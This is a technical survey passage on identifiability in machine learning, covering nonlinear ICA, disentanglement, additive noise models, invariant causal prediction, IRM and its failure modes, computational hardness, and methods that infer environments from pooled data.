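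Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources from observed mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this problem has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The construction takes two continuous signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ and replaces $x_2$ with its conditional rank, the probability that the second signal would be smaller than $x_2$ given the value of $x_1$. This rank is uniform whatever $x_1$ is, so $x_1$ and the rank are independent and could be taken for the sources, even if both signals were mixtures. Taking the signals in the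 other order gives a different solution, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes. Step 2 of Lin and colleagues' proof reverses Darmois's operation, producing a variable from uniform noise instead of extracting uniform noise from an observed variable.

A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each underlying factor of the data, such as the position or size of an object in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't identify one. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the distribution. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1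 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A generator could start from either pair and produce the same images, but a representation that separates one pair mixes the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of a penalty) seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without the true factors. They left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, since real data may have a structure that suits a method's inductive bias (its built-in preference for some solutions over others). Theorem 1 shows that adding a label doesn't remove the ambiguity.

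### Is the second process contrived?

In the two-bit example, step 2 amounts to copying colour with 15% errors, which is no stranger than copying shape with 25% errors. A reader who accepts the proof may still doubt that real labels come from inverse distribution functions fitted to a dataset, but this example gives little reason for that doubt.

The objection is stronger with continuous variables. Let $X$ and $N$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let $Y = X + N$. The distribution of $Y$ is a triangle that peaks at 0 and reaches zero at −2 and 2. To describe the same data with $Y$ as the cause, one must draw $Y$ from this triangle and then draw $X$ uniformly from an interval of width $2 - |Y|$. Unlike the description with $X$ as the cause, this one requires a coincidence. The interval has to shrink to zero width exactly where the triangle ends, and the two distributions have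 to combine to make $X$ uniform. If the distribution of $Y$ changed a little while the mechanism stayed the same, $X$ would no longer be uniform.

*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) formalizes this intuition. It derives a lower bound on the information that the distribution of the supposed cause and the supposed mechanism must share when the model reverses cause and effect. It then postulates that the shortest description of a cause and its effect describes the distribution of the cause and the mechanism separately. A model in which the two must share information is therefore unlikely to be the true one.

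This is a good reason to prefer one process to the other, but it depends on the postulate, which we can't confirm from $P(X, Y)$. Datasets made by people may well violate the postulate. For example, someone who selects images to balance the classes is adjusting the distribution of the inputs based on how inputs determine labels.

### Restricting the form of the mechanisms

If preferring simple mechanisms is reasonable, one can make the stronger assumption that every mechanism belongs to a limited class. This assumption can restore identification, because the second process may fall outside the class.

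Suppose $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus noise, $Y = \phi X + N$, with $\phi$ not zero and $N$ independent of $X$. Peters, Mooij and colleagues show that a linear model with independent noise also fits in the other direction if and only if both $X$ and $N$ are Gaussian. In the uniform example, the best linear prediction of $X$ from $Y$ is $Y/2$, with a residual of $(X - N)/2$. At $Y = 2$ the residual must be 0, but at $Y = 0$ it can be anything between −1 and 1. The residual is therefore uncorrelated with $Y$ but not independent of it, so the reverse linear model fails. If $X$ and $N$ were Gaussian, zero correlation would imply independence, and both directions would fit. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains the same exception in linear ICA: rotating a set of independent standard Gaussian sources does not change their distribution, so the original sources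 can't be identified from the data.

Additive noise models allow curved relations. Each variable $X_j$ is a function of its direct causes $\mathrm{PA}_j$ plus independent noise, $X_j = f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j) + N_j$. Peters, Mooij and colleagues showed that the causal direction is usually identifiable in these models too. When the function and noise distribution are fixed, the distributions of the cause that fail their test for identifiability all lie, under mild conditions, in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, only a linear function can fail the test.

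These theorems assume that the graph includes all common causes. Pooling can break that assumption, because a hidden environment that changes several variables is an unobserved common cause. The additive-noise idea can still work on pooled data in a simple case. Suppose $Y = f(X_v) + N$, with the same function and noise distribution in every environment, so that the noise is independent of $X_v$ in the pooled data too. Suppose also that the spurious feature is $X_s = c_e Y + M$, where $M$ is independent noise and the coefficient $c_e$ depends on the environment. In the pooled data, the scatter of $X_s$ around its average line grows with the size of $Y$, so the noise in this mechanism is no longer additive. By the argument of the 2009 paper, such a mechanism is unlikely to look like an additive noise model in the wrong direction. A learner who assumes additive noise could therefore regress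 $Y$ on each feature, keep the feature that is independent of its regression's residual, and probably find $X_v$ without any environment labels.

The same approach doesn't help with the two-bit example. For bits, the counterpart of additive noise is a label that copies a feature and flips with a probability that doesn't depend on the feature's value. The label relates to both shape and colour this way, with different flip rates. Both processes consist of a fair coin and two noisy copies, so any restriction that excluded one and kept the other would have to depend on the rates or the names of the features.

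Some of the evidence for a restriction comes from data. If additive noise fits in neither direction, the assumption is false for that pair of variables. If it fits in only one direction, the asymmetry is a real finding about the data, but drawing a causal conclusion from it requires the assumption. In the uniform example, no sample counts against the reverse process with its shrinking interval, so a learner can reject that process only by assuming in advance that mechanisms don't have that form.

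Some restrictions are fragile. Peters, Mooij and colleagues mention that linear Gaussian models become identifiable if all the noise terms have equal variance. But recording one variable in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its noise variance by a million, so the assumption can hold for at most one choice of relative units.

Learning from many kinds of mechanism doesn't avoid the problem. Qiao and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic data from a wide range of causal models, so that it could propose a graph for a new dataset without a user choosing the mechanism. Their guarantee holds only if no wrong graph can reproduce the true distribution with any mechanism in the permitted range. A wider range is more likely to include the true mechanism, but it makes this condition harder to meet, and the condition would fail if the range included every mechanism.

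Information about environments can replace these restrictions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* shows that, under its invariance assumptions, two auxiliary environments are enough to identify the causal graph of any acyclic model with invertible mechanisms. The mechanisms need not be linear, and the noise need not be additive.

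## What labelled environments identify, and when they still fail

In the two-bit example, environment labels let the learner tell the two processes apart by comparing agreement rates between environments. With more features, the labels may identify only some of the direct causes, or none. The outcome depends on what differs between the environments and how the learner chooses among the feature sets that pass a test of invariance.

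### Invariant causal prediction

The procedure of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, invariant causal prediction (ICP), takes labelled data and has three steps:

1. For every set $S$ of features, including the empty set, test whether $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment.
2. Keep each set that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that belong to every kept set.

Write $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ for the set of direct causes of $Y$ (its "parents" in the causal graph). If no environment interferes with the equation for $Y$, this set is invariant. A test that wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$ therefore keeps $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Whenever it does, the reported set $\hat{S}$ can't contain anything else, because every reported feature belongs to every kept set. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational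 Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, state the resulting guarantee as

$$\Pr\bigl(\hat{S} \subseteq \mathrm{PA}(Y)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Mistakes about the other sets can't invalidate this guarantee, so ICP doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. But the guarantee only limits false inclusions, so reporting no variables always satisfies it.

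ICP returns the empty set on the two-bit example. In process 1, $\{X_1\}$ passes, and the empty set also passes because the classes are balanced in both environments. These two sets share no features, so their intersection is empty. The problem also occurs beyond toy examples. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, note that ICP's intersection is often empty.

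A different second environment would fix this. Suppose $X_1$ equals 1 in 80% of its examples instead of 50%, and nothing else changes. The label then equals 1 in 65% of those examples, so the empty set fails the test. The sets $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ still fail, so ICP reports $X_1$.

Wu and colleagues replace the tests with a probability for each set. Under their model,

$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(S) \prod_e \prod_i \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})},$$

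where $i$ runs over the examples in environment $e$, $p_e$ is the distribution of the label given $X_S$ in that environment, and $g$ is the corresponding distribution in the pooled data. If $S$ is invariant, every ratio is 1. If it isn't, $g$ fits the examples worse than the separate $p_e$ do, and the product shrinks as data accumulate. The formula makes the cost of pooling easy to see: pooled data supply the numerator but not the denominator.

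### The family of invariant sets

The full set of direct causes stays invariant when we add variables that are not effects of $Y$. Patel showed when these are the only invariant sets. Besides a fixed equation for $Y$, the theorem needs two conditions on the environments:

- **Parent activation:** for every set that leaves out a direct cause, $P(Y \mid X_S)$ differs between some two environments.
- **Descendant activation:** the same is true of every set that contains a descendant of $Y$, meaning a direct or indirect effect.

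The family of invariant sets is then exactly

$$\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{inv}} = \{\, S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S, \;\; S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset \,\},$$

where $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ is the set of descendants. The direct causes are the unique smallest member of this family and the intersection of all its members. ICP would therefore report all of them if its tests made no errors.

The proof is short because the conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, since each one states that a certain kind of set fails. Patel acknowledges that the theorem doesn't derive these conditions from weaker facts about the causal graph. The theorem is useful because it separates two requirements that researchers often combine under the term "sufficiently diverse" environments.

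Parent activation is enough to make the direct causes the smallest invariant set, because every invariant set then contains $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$, and $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ is itself invariant. Descendant activation is the relevant condition for a learner that picks the most predictive invariant set, as IRM does. When this condition alone holds, no invariant set contains an effect of $Y$, and no set without effects of $Y$ predicts $Y$ better than the direct causes do.

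| How the learner chooses | Condition it needs | Error if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of all invariant sets (ICP) | Parent activation | Leaves out direct causes |
| Invariant set with the best predictions | Descendant activation | May include effects of $Y$ |

Gu and colleagues describe the same contrast for unlimited data. ICP returns a subset of the direct causes, possibly empty. Regression methods that penalise departures from invariance keep all the direct causes but may also keep other members of the Markov blanket of $Y$ (its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects).

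### Environments that differ in the wrong places

Gu and colleagues give a small linear model in which parent activation fails:

$$Y \leftarrow 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_0, \qquad X_3 \leftarrow \frac{b_e Y + \varepsilon_3}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an irrelevant feature $X_4$ are independent standard Gaussians in both environments, and only the coefficient $b_e$ changes. Leaving out $X_1$ or $X_2$ makes the relation with $Y$ noisier, but by the same amount in both environments. All eight subsets of $\{X_1, X_2, X_4\}$ therefore pass, including the empty set, and ICP returns no features. The best-predicting invariant sets are $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_4\}$, which give the same predictions, so a learner that chooses the most accurate invariant set still finds the right rule.

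Patel's simulations show the same weakness with 1,000 features, of which four were direct causes. Each run was scored by dividing the number of features in both the reported and true sets by the number in either set. The intersection rule scored 0.41 when every altered environment disturbed every direct cause, 0.15 when each cause was disturbed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no cause was disturbed. The score fell mainly because the rule reported fewer features, and it never averaged more than 0.12 false inclusions per run. Patel did not run the matching experiment for descendant activation.

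Disturbing every direct cause isn't always enough, because the disturbances can cancel. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, and one environment raises the mean of $X_1$ by 1 and lowers the mean of $X_2$ by 1. The distribution of $Y$ doesn't change, so the empty set passes. Zhang and colleagues give explicit conditions that exclude such cases in a linear Gaussian model with independent causes. If a set leaves out causes with coefficients $\beta_j$, means $\mu_j^{(e)}$ and variances $(\sigma_j^{(e)})^2$, then at least one of the sums

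$$\sum_j \beta_j \mu_j^{(e)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \beta_j^2 (\sigma_j^{(e)})^2$$

must differ between some two environments. They add a similar condition for sets with extra spurious features, and another to ensure that spurious features can't exactly make up for a missing cause. Patel mentions a different way for a disturbance to disappear. If $Y$ responds to its causes through a curve that flattens out, a large shift in one cause can push $Y$ onto the flat part, where shifts in the others have no effect.

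Cancellation can hide an effect of $Y$ as well. In another example from Gu and colleagues, $X_1$ has variance ½, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance ½, and $X_2 = s_e Y + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1. The coefficient $s_e$ is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_2$ has the coefficient

$$\frac{s_e}{s_e^2 + 1} = 0.4$$

in both, even though the strength of the effect has quadrupled. A test that compares only regression coefficients, or only the mean of $Y$ given $X_2$, therefore accepts $X_2$. Predictive loss doesn't settle the matter either: the mean squared errors for $X_2$ are 0.8 and 0.2, those for $X_1$ are 0.5 and 0.5, and both pairs add up to 1. A test of the whole distribution $P(Y \mid X_2)$ does reject $X_2$, because the spread of $Y$ around its predicted value differs between the environments.

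The two-bit example can also show what happens when only descendant activation fails. Let shape, $X_1$, equal 1 in 50% of examples in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2, and let $Y$ copy it with probability 0.75. This time, let colour, $X_2$, copy $Y$ with probability 0.85 in both environments. Colour alone is unstable because the class proportions differ between environments. When $X_2 = 1$, the label is 1 in 85% of cases in environment 1 and 91% in environment 2. But $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is stable, since $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ is the same in both. ICP intersects $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and returns shape. IRM keeps both features because they predict better together, and it will do badly if the link between colour and label later reverses.

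Colour could still be a cause of the label, because these data could also come from a process in which shape influences colour, both influence the label, and the environments change only how common each shape is. Parent activation fails in that process because no environment changes the mechanism that produces colour. ICP's report of $X_1$ would still be correct, but incomplete, because it leaves out colour.

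All of this assumes that the equation for $Y$ is the same in every environment. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $Y = X_1 + c_e X_2 + \text{noise}$, with $c_e$ equal to 1 in some environments and −1 in others. $X_2$ is a direct cause of $Y$ everywhere, but IRM drops it because no single coefficient is right in every environment. Dropping $X_2$ is the right choice for the worst case, but it discards useful information if somebody knows the sign of $c_e$ in the environment where they will use the predictor. Choraria and colleagues suggest running IRM separately on groups of environments that share a mechanism. Without outside information about the groups, the work needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of environments.

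### A spurious feature that never varies

In the most serious failure, no method can determine which features are invariant. Suppose the classes are balanced, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training environments, and colour agrees with it 85% of the time in both. Add a third feature $X_3$, say the thickness of the pen stroke, that agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The environment labels reveal that $X_3$ is unstable, but they don't help with shape and colour, whose agreement rates are the same in both environments.

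In one process, shape causes the label and the label causes colour. In another, colour causes the label and the label causes shape. The label also causes $X_3$ in both. The two processes give the same joint distribution of all four variables in environment 1, and likewise in environment 2. The earlier argument about pooled data therefore also applies to data with environment labels, and no algorithm can reliably identify the invariant feature under both processes.

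More data or more environments of the same kind would not help. If a thousand hospitals all treat an irrelevant marking on their scans the same way, they provide no more evidence about that marking than one hospital does. The two processes differ only in environments outside the training data, where the link between the label and its effect may change.

Chen and colleagues argue this as a general result for graph data, such as molecules. If some spurious part of a graph has the same relation to the label in every training environment, no learning algorithm can distinguish it from the invariant part. Their proof considers an algorithm that receives pooled data, although they assert that environment labels would not help. Swapping shape and colour proves the labelled case for binary features. With continuous features, restrictions on the mechanisms, such as additive noise, can sometimes distinguish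 the invariant feature from the spurious one, as they can with pooled data.

The condition concerns the distribution of the label given the feature, which can change even when the mechanism that produces the feature is fixed. In the example where environment 2 had more images with $X_1 = 1$, colour copied the label at a constant rate, but $P(Y \mid X_2)$ still changed, so ICP could report shape. A fixed spurious mechanism is therefore most harmful when the causes of the label don't vary either.

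In the Gaussian model of Zhou and colleagues, the invariant part of the input has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious part is $X_{\mathrm{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$, so each spurious feature is a multiple of $Y$ plus noise, and the vector $\mu_e$ contains the multiples for environment $e$. If $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, all the environments have the same distribution and the environment labels contain no information.

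### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to select the invariant features from a list. Kamath and colleagues prove this for two-bit environments. It also holds in Zhou and colleagues' model if the multiple for every spurious feature differs between the two environments, because any set containing a spurious feature then has an unstable relation to the label.

Images and text call for more environments, because the learner doesn't have a list of meaningful features. It has a vector of $d$ numbers and looks for useful combinations of them. In the model above, let the invariant part have $k$ dimensions and the spurious part $d - k$. A direction $v$ in the spurious part gives the combination

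$$v^\top X_{\mathrm{sp}} = (v^\top \mu_e)\, Y + \text{noise}.$$

If $v^\top \mu_e$ is the same in every environment, this combination is a spurious feature that never varies. With $E$ environments, the differences between the vectors $\mu_e$ span at most $E - 1$ dimensions. If $E - 1$ is smaller than $d - k$, some direction $v$ is perpendicular to all the differences and goes undetected, even if every coordinate of $\mu_e$ changes.

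Excluding such directions therefore takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments. Zhou and colleagues proved that the invariant subspace is identifiable if the differences span all $d - k$ dimensions, except at special parameter values where effects cancel exactly. They present this condition as sufficient and note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. A representation with 512 coordinates, 12 of them invariant, generally requires at least 501 environments.

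Two other results for linear models have similar counts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that linear IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold as $d - k + 1$. With fewer, a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem covers a linear representation of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs and requires more than

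$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments. For $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, that means at least 14. The environments must also be in "linear general position", a condition that rules out sets of environments whose variances and correlations are too closely related to one another.

Collecting hundreds of environments may be realistic for a company with many users, but not for a study with five hospitals. Having many environments also isn't sufficient, because ten that shift the spurious features in ten different directions can reveal more than a hundred near-copies.

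### The penalty that IRM uses in practice

Even where the labelled distributions determine the right predictor, a particular method may miss it. The penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues used in place of IRM's hard constraint gives an objective known as IRMv1:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{\!2} \, \right].$$

The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictor's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. It covers only this kind of change, whereas the original constraint covers every kind.

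Kamath and colleagues found a simple case where the difference matters. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. With the label coded as $\pm 1$, consider predictors that always output the sign indicated by shape, with size $a$ if colour agrees with shape and size $b$ if it doesn't. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. For squared error, the penalty is zero if

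$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

in each training environment. One solution is $a = b = 0.8$, the predictor that ignores colour. Another is $a \approx 0.956$ and $b \approx 0.294$, which relies on colour to decide how confident to be. It has a lower training loss, so a learner with a very large $\lambda$ chooses it.

Extra environments of this kind don't help. Both sides of the equation are straight-line functions of $\beta$, so a solution that works for two values of $\beta$ works for all of them. The colour-dependent predictor therefore has zero penalty in every such environment, including the ones where it predicts badly.

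Kamath and colleagues tested the predictors on an environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Full IRM had a loss of 0.18, and ordinary training (ERM) had a loss of 0.28. The simplified version of IRM, which is meant to protect against the spurious feature, did worse than both, with a loss of 0.38. All three still predict the class that shape indicates and are right 90% of the time, so their losses differ only because of misplaced confidence.

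Solving the equation for other noise levels shows that the colour-dependent solution exists only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. In Colored MNIST they disagree 25% of the time, and the simplified version finds the same predictor as full IRM, so the benchmark used to introduce the method could not reveal this fault. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem about general position doesn't rule out the fault, because it assumes additive noise and, as Kamath and colleagues point out, random sign flips don't fit that assumption.

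Kamath and colleagues report another weakness of the penalty, citing Rosenfeld and colleagues. If inputs from different environments barely overlap, a predictor can in effect memorise which environment an input came from. It can then match IRM on the training environments and come close to the best possible value of the IRMv1 objective, yet do no better than ERM in distant environments.

### How much data the comparison needs

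Small differences between environments are hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues quantify this with a separation parameter $\gamma$, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones. In their model, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half this number, every method's worst-case error stays above a fixed constant. With more than twice this number, some method's error shrinks as data accumulate. Halving the separation quadruples the data needed, for the same reason that it takes four times as many coin tosses to detect half the bias. The formula also assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, since a large $\gamma$ in one direction doesn't help with the others. Wu and colleagues likewise proved that their posterior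 settles on the true set faster when the environments are more varied.

Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments fit this account. With 20 features, four of them invariant in the standard setting, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker. In Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background predicts the type of bird, the "high diversity" setting also removed the shared bias between background and label. IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74% to 86%, but ERM, which ignores environment labels, improved more, from 68% to 84%. Much of the gain must therefore come from the weaker spurious correlation, not from better use of the environments. On Colored MNIST, IRM still beat ERM by seven percentage points on the worst-case measure when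 the training environments did not differ. Identification can't explain that advantage, because the environment labels carried no information.

The test of invariance can also go wrong. The two badly calibrated designs in Patel's simulations often rejected invariance when only the distribution of $X_S$, not $P(Y \mid X_S)$, differed between environments. The design with a false rejection rate of 0.493 compared examples with similar predicted labels, but these could still have quite different features. The design with a rate of 1.000 estimated the probability of each environment given the features, and it failed because strong interventions made the environment nearly certain.

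Strong interventions make unstable features easier to expose, but they also make the environments so different that few examples from different environments have similar features. Patel's preferred test compared examples within clusters of similar inputs. Its false rejection rates were between 0.060 and 0.087, but it detected only 28% of cases in which an effect of $Y$ had been added to the full set of direct causes. A version without the clusters detected 86%, but its false rejection rate reached 0.160 for one type of mechanism.

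ICP's guarantee holds only if the test keeps the true set of direct causes, so these false rejections undermine it. The guaranteed probability falls from 95% to about 51% at a false rejection rate of 0.493, and to zero at a rate of 1.000. Even with the preferred test, Patel's intersection rule averaged 0.38 false inclusions per run with 1,000 examples, although it made none with 2,000.

### The cost of searching

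With $d$ features, ICP has $2^d$ sets to test, more than a billion when $d = 30$. Gu and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this search. To remove all statistical difficulties, they assumed that the learner knows the exact variances and covariances in two environments. The learner only has to decide whether some non-empty set of features has the same regression coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient nonzero.

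Gu and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. They show how to turn any such list, in polynomial time, into a pair of covariance matrices whose invariant sets correspond one-to-one to the satisfying choices. A polynomial-time method for finding invariant sets would therefore also solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

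The conclusion depends only on the widely held but unproved conjecture that P is not equal to NP. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms for the hardest cases but doesn't imply that those cases take exponential time. Gu and colleagues used a randomised conversion to prove a similar result for problems in which every best-predicting invariant set gives the same predictions, so identifiability doesn't remove the difficulty. They also extended the hardness result to ICP's stricter test, which compares whole distributions.

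In ordinary prediction, a computer can find the best linear predictor for 30 features almost instantly, and fast approximations give reasonable prediction errors for problems with many irrelevant features. Gu and colleagues show that no such approximation exists for invariant prediction in general, unless P equals NP.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that invariant learning can be computationally hard, but their result needs a stronger assumption. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a certain kind of sparse prediction problem, in which the label depends on an unknown combination of a few features. They then add one spurious feature whose link to the label varies between environments. Finding the invariant direction in the combined problem requires solving the original one. The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which asks for a hidden group of fully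 connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues say it doesn't follow from known results about that problem. In addition, the difficulty in their construction comes from finding the sparse combination, which would be just as hard with a single environment. Gu and colleagues' theorem is therefore better evidence that invariance itself is hard to compute.

Real problems may be easier than the worst case. Wu and colleagues replaced the full search with an approximation that gives each feature its own probability of being invariant, and applied it to gene data with 6,169 features, too many to test every set. Gu and colleagues offer an estimator with an adjustable limit on computation. At a low setting, it is fast and provably recovers the direct causes if the relations among the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure. At the highest setting, it no longer needs that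 structure, but the computation becomes impractical for large numbers of features.

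## Inferring environments from pooled data

When pooled data lacks environment labels, environment inference methods try to guess them by dividing the data into groups. They then run an invariance method, or something similar, on those groups. The impossibility result applies to the whole procedure, so any success must depend on an assumption about the data. Most of these methods assume that a neural network learns spurious features more readily than invariant ones.

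### Splitting the data by a reference model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method known as EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the pooled data and freeze it as the reference model $\tilde\Phi$.
2. Find the division into two environments on which the reference model most violates invariance.
3. Train a new model with IRM, or another method that needs environment labels, on these two environments.

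Step 2 turns IRM's penalty around. IRM holds the environments fixed and looks for a representation with a small penalty, while EIIL holds the representation fixed and looks for environments with a large one. Each example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The risk in that environment is then

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

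and EIIL chooses the probabilities to maximise

$$C^{EI}(\tilde\Phi, q) = \bigl\| \nabla_w \tilde R^e(w \circ \tilde\Phi, q) \bigr\|.$$

This is the gradient from the IRMv1 penalty with respect to the scale of the model's outputs. In a two-class problem, scaling up the outputs lowers the loss on examples the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. These effects partly cancel in an environment that contains both kinds of example, so the penalty is largest when one environment contains all the examples the model gets right and the other contains all those it gets wrong.

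In the two-bit example, suppose the reference model predicts the class that colour indicates. One environment then gets the 85% of examples in which colour matches the label, and the other gets the remaining 15%, so colour's agreement rate is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Shape matches the label in $0.6375/0.85 = 75\%$ of the first environment and $0.1125/0.15 = 75\%$ of the second. Because shape's agreement rate is the same in both environments and colour's is not, IRM keeps shape and drops colour.

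If the reference model follows shape instead, the same procedure produces one environment where shape matches the label 100% of the time and another where it matches 0% of the time, while colour matches 85% of the time in both. IRM therefore drops shape and keeps colour. In this example, EIIL drops whichever feature the reference model uses and keeps the other.

Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the condition for success, which is that the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. The proposition concerns a binary invariant feature $v$, a binary spurious feature $z$ and environments that differ in how often the label $y$ agrees with $z$. A reference model that uses only $z$ violates the invariance constraint as much as possible, and one division with the largest possible violation puts the examples with $y = z$ in one environment and those with $y \neq z$ in the other.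 They acknowledge that this requires knowing $z$ in advance or having a model that extracts it, and that they can't guarantee the best division if the reference model uses a mixture of features.

The proposition also doesn't imply that this division is unique. Putting each of the two classes in its own environment violates the constraint just as much. Every feature's relation to the label, including shape's, is then unstable.

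Ordinary training on Colored MNIST relies mostly on colour. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM with the true environment labels. EIIL could beat IRM because the rate at which colour agrees with the label differs much more between its inferred environments than between the original ones, where the rates are 80% and 90%.

EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure for this dataset, is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group and needs group labels to do so, reached 84.6%. Reference models that had not finished training worked better on this dataset. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour early in training.

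"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" also tests the premise that the reference model learns colour. It varies the label noise in Colored MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label, while colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM worked well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned shape. A reference model hand-coded to use only colour gave good results at every noise level. Inferring environments and then training an invariant model on them therefore works if the reference model relies on colour, but the pooled data can't confirm that it does.

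### Other signs of a spurious feature

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, look for a relation that varies instead of a model that makes errors. Their method, HRM, assumes that the relation between the label and the spurious part of the input, $P(Y \mid \Psi)$, can change arbitrarily between environments. This creates a circular problem, because finding the environments requires $\Psi$, and finding $\Psi$ requires the environments. HRM starts by treating the whole input as $\Psi$ and alternates between two steps. It first fits several prediction curves to the data at once and assigns example $(\Psi, Y)$ to cluster $j$ with probability

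$$\frac{q_j\, h_j(\Psi, Y)}{\sum_k q_k\, h_k(\Psi, Y)},$$

where $q_j$ is the cluster's share of the data and $h_j$ is a Gaussian density centred on curve $j$'s prediction of $Y$. It then runs an invariance method on the clusters, and the features that this method rejects become the new $\Psi$. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) applies the same idea to learned representations instead of raw features.

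HRM needs the differences between clusters to come mainly from spurious features. This assumption can seem safer than it is in an example by Liu, Hu and colleagues, where photographs of cats and dogs come from two recorded environments. In both, cats appear by water and dogs on grass 90% of the time, so comparing the environments gives no reason to reject the background. Splitting each environment into its typical 90% and atypical 10% shows that the background is unstable. But the animal always matches the label in this example, so no split could make the animal look unstable. If some labels were wrong, one could just as well split the photographs by whether the animal matches the label, and an invariance method would then reject the animal and keep the background.

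Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, assume that spurious features are easier to learn. Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side. The first, biased network uses a modified loss, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so the examples that the network already fits well count for more, which reinforces whatever it learned first. The second network trains on all the examples, each with the weight

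$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. Examples that only the biased network finds difficult get weights close to 1.

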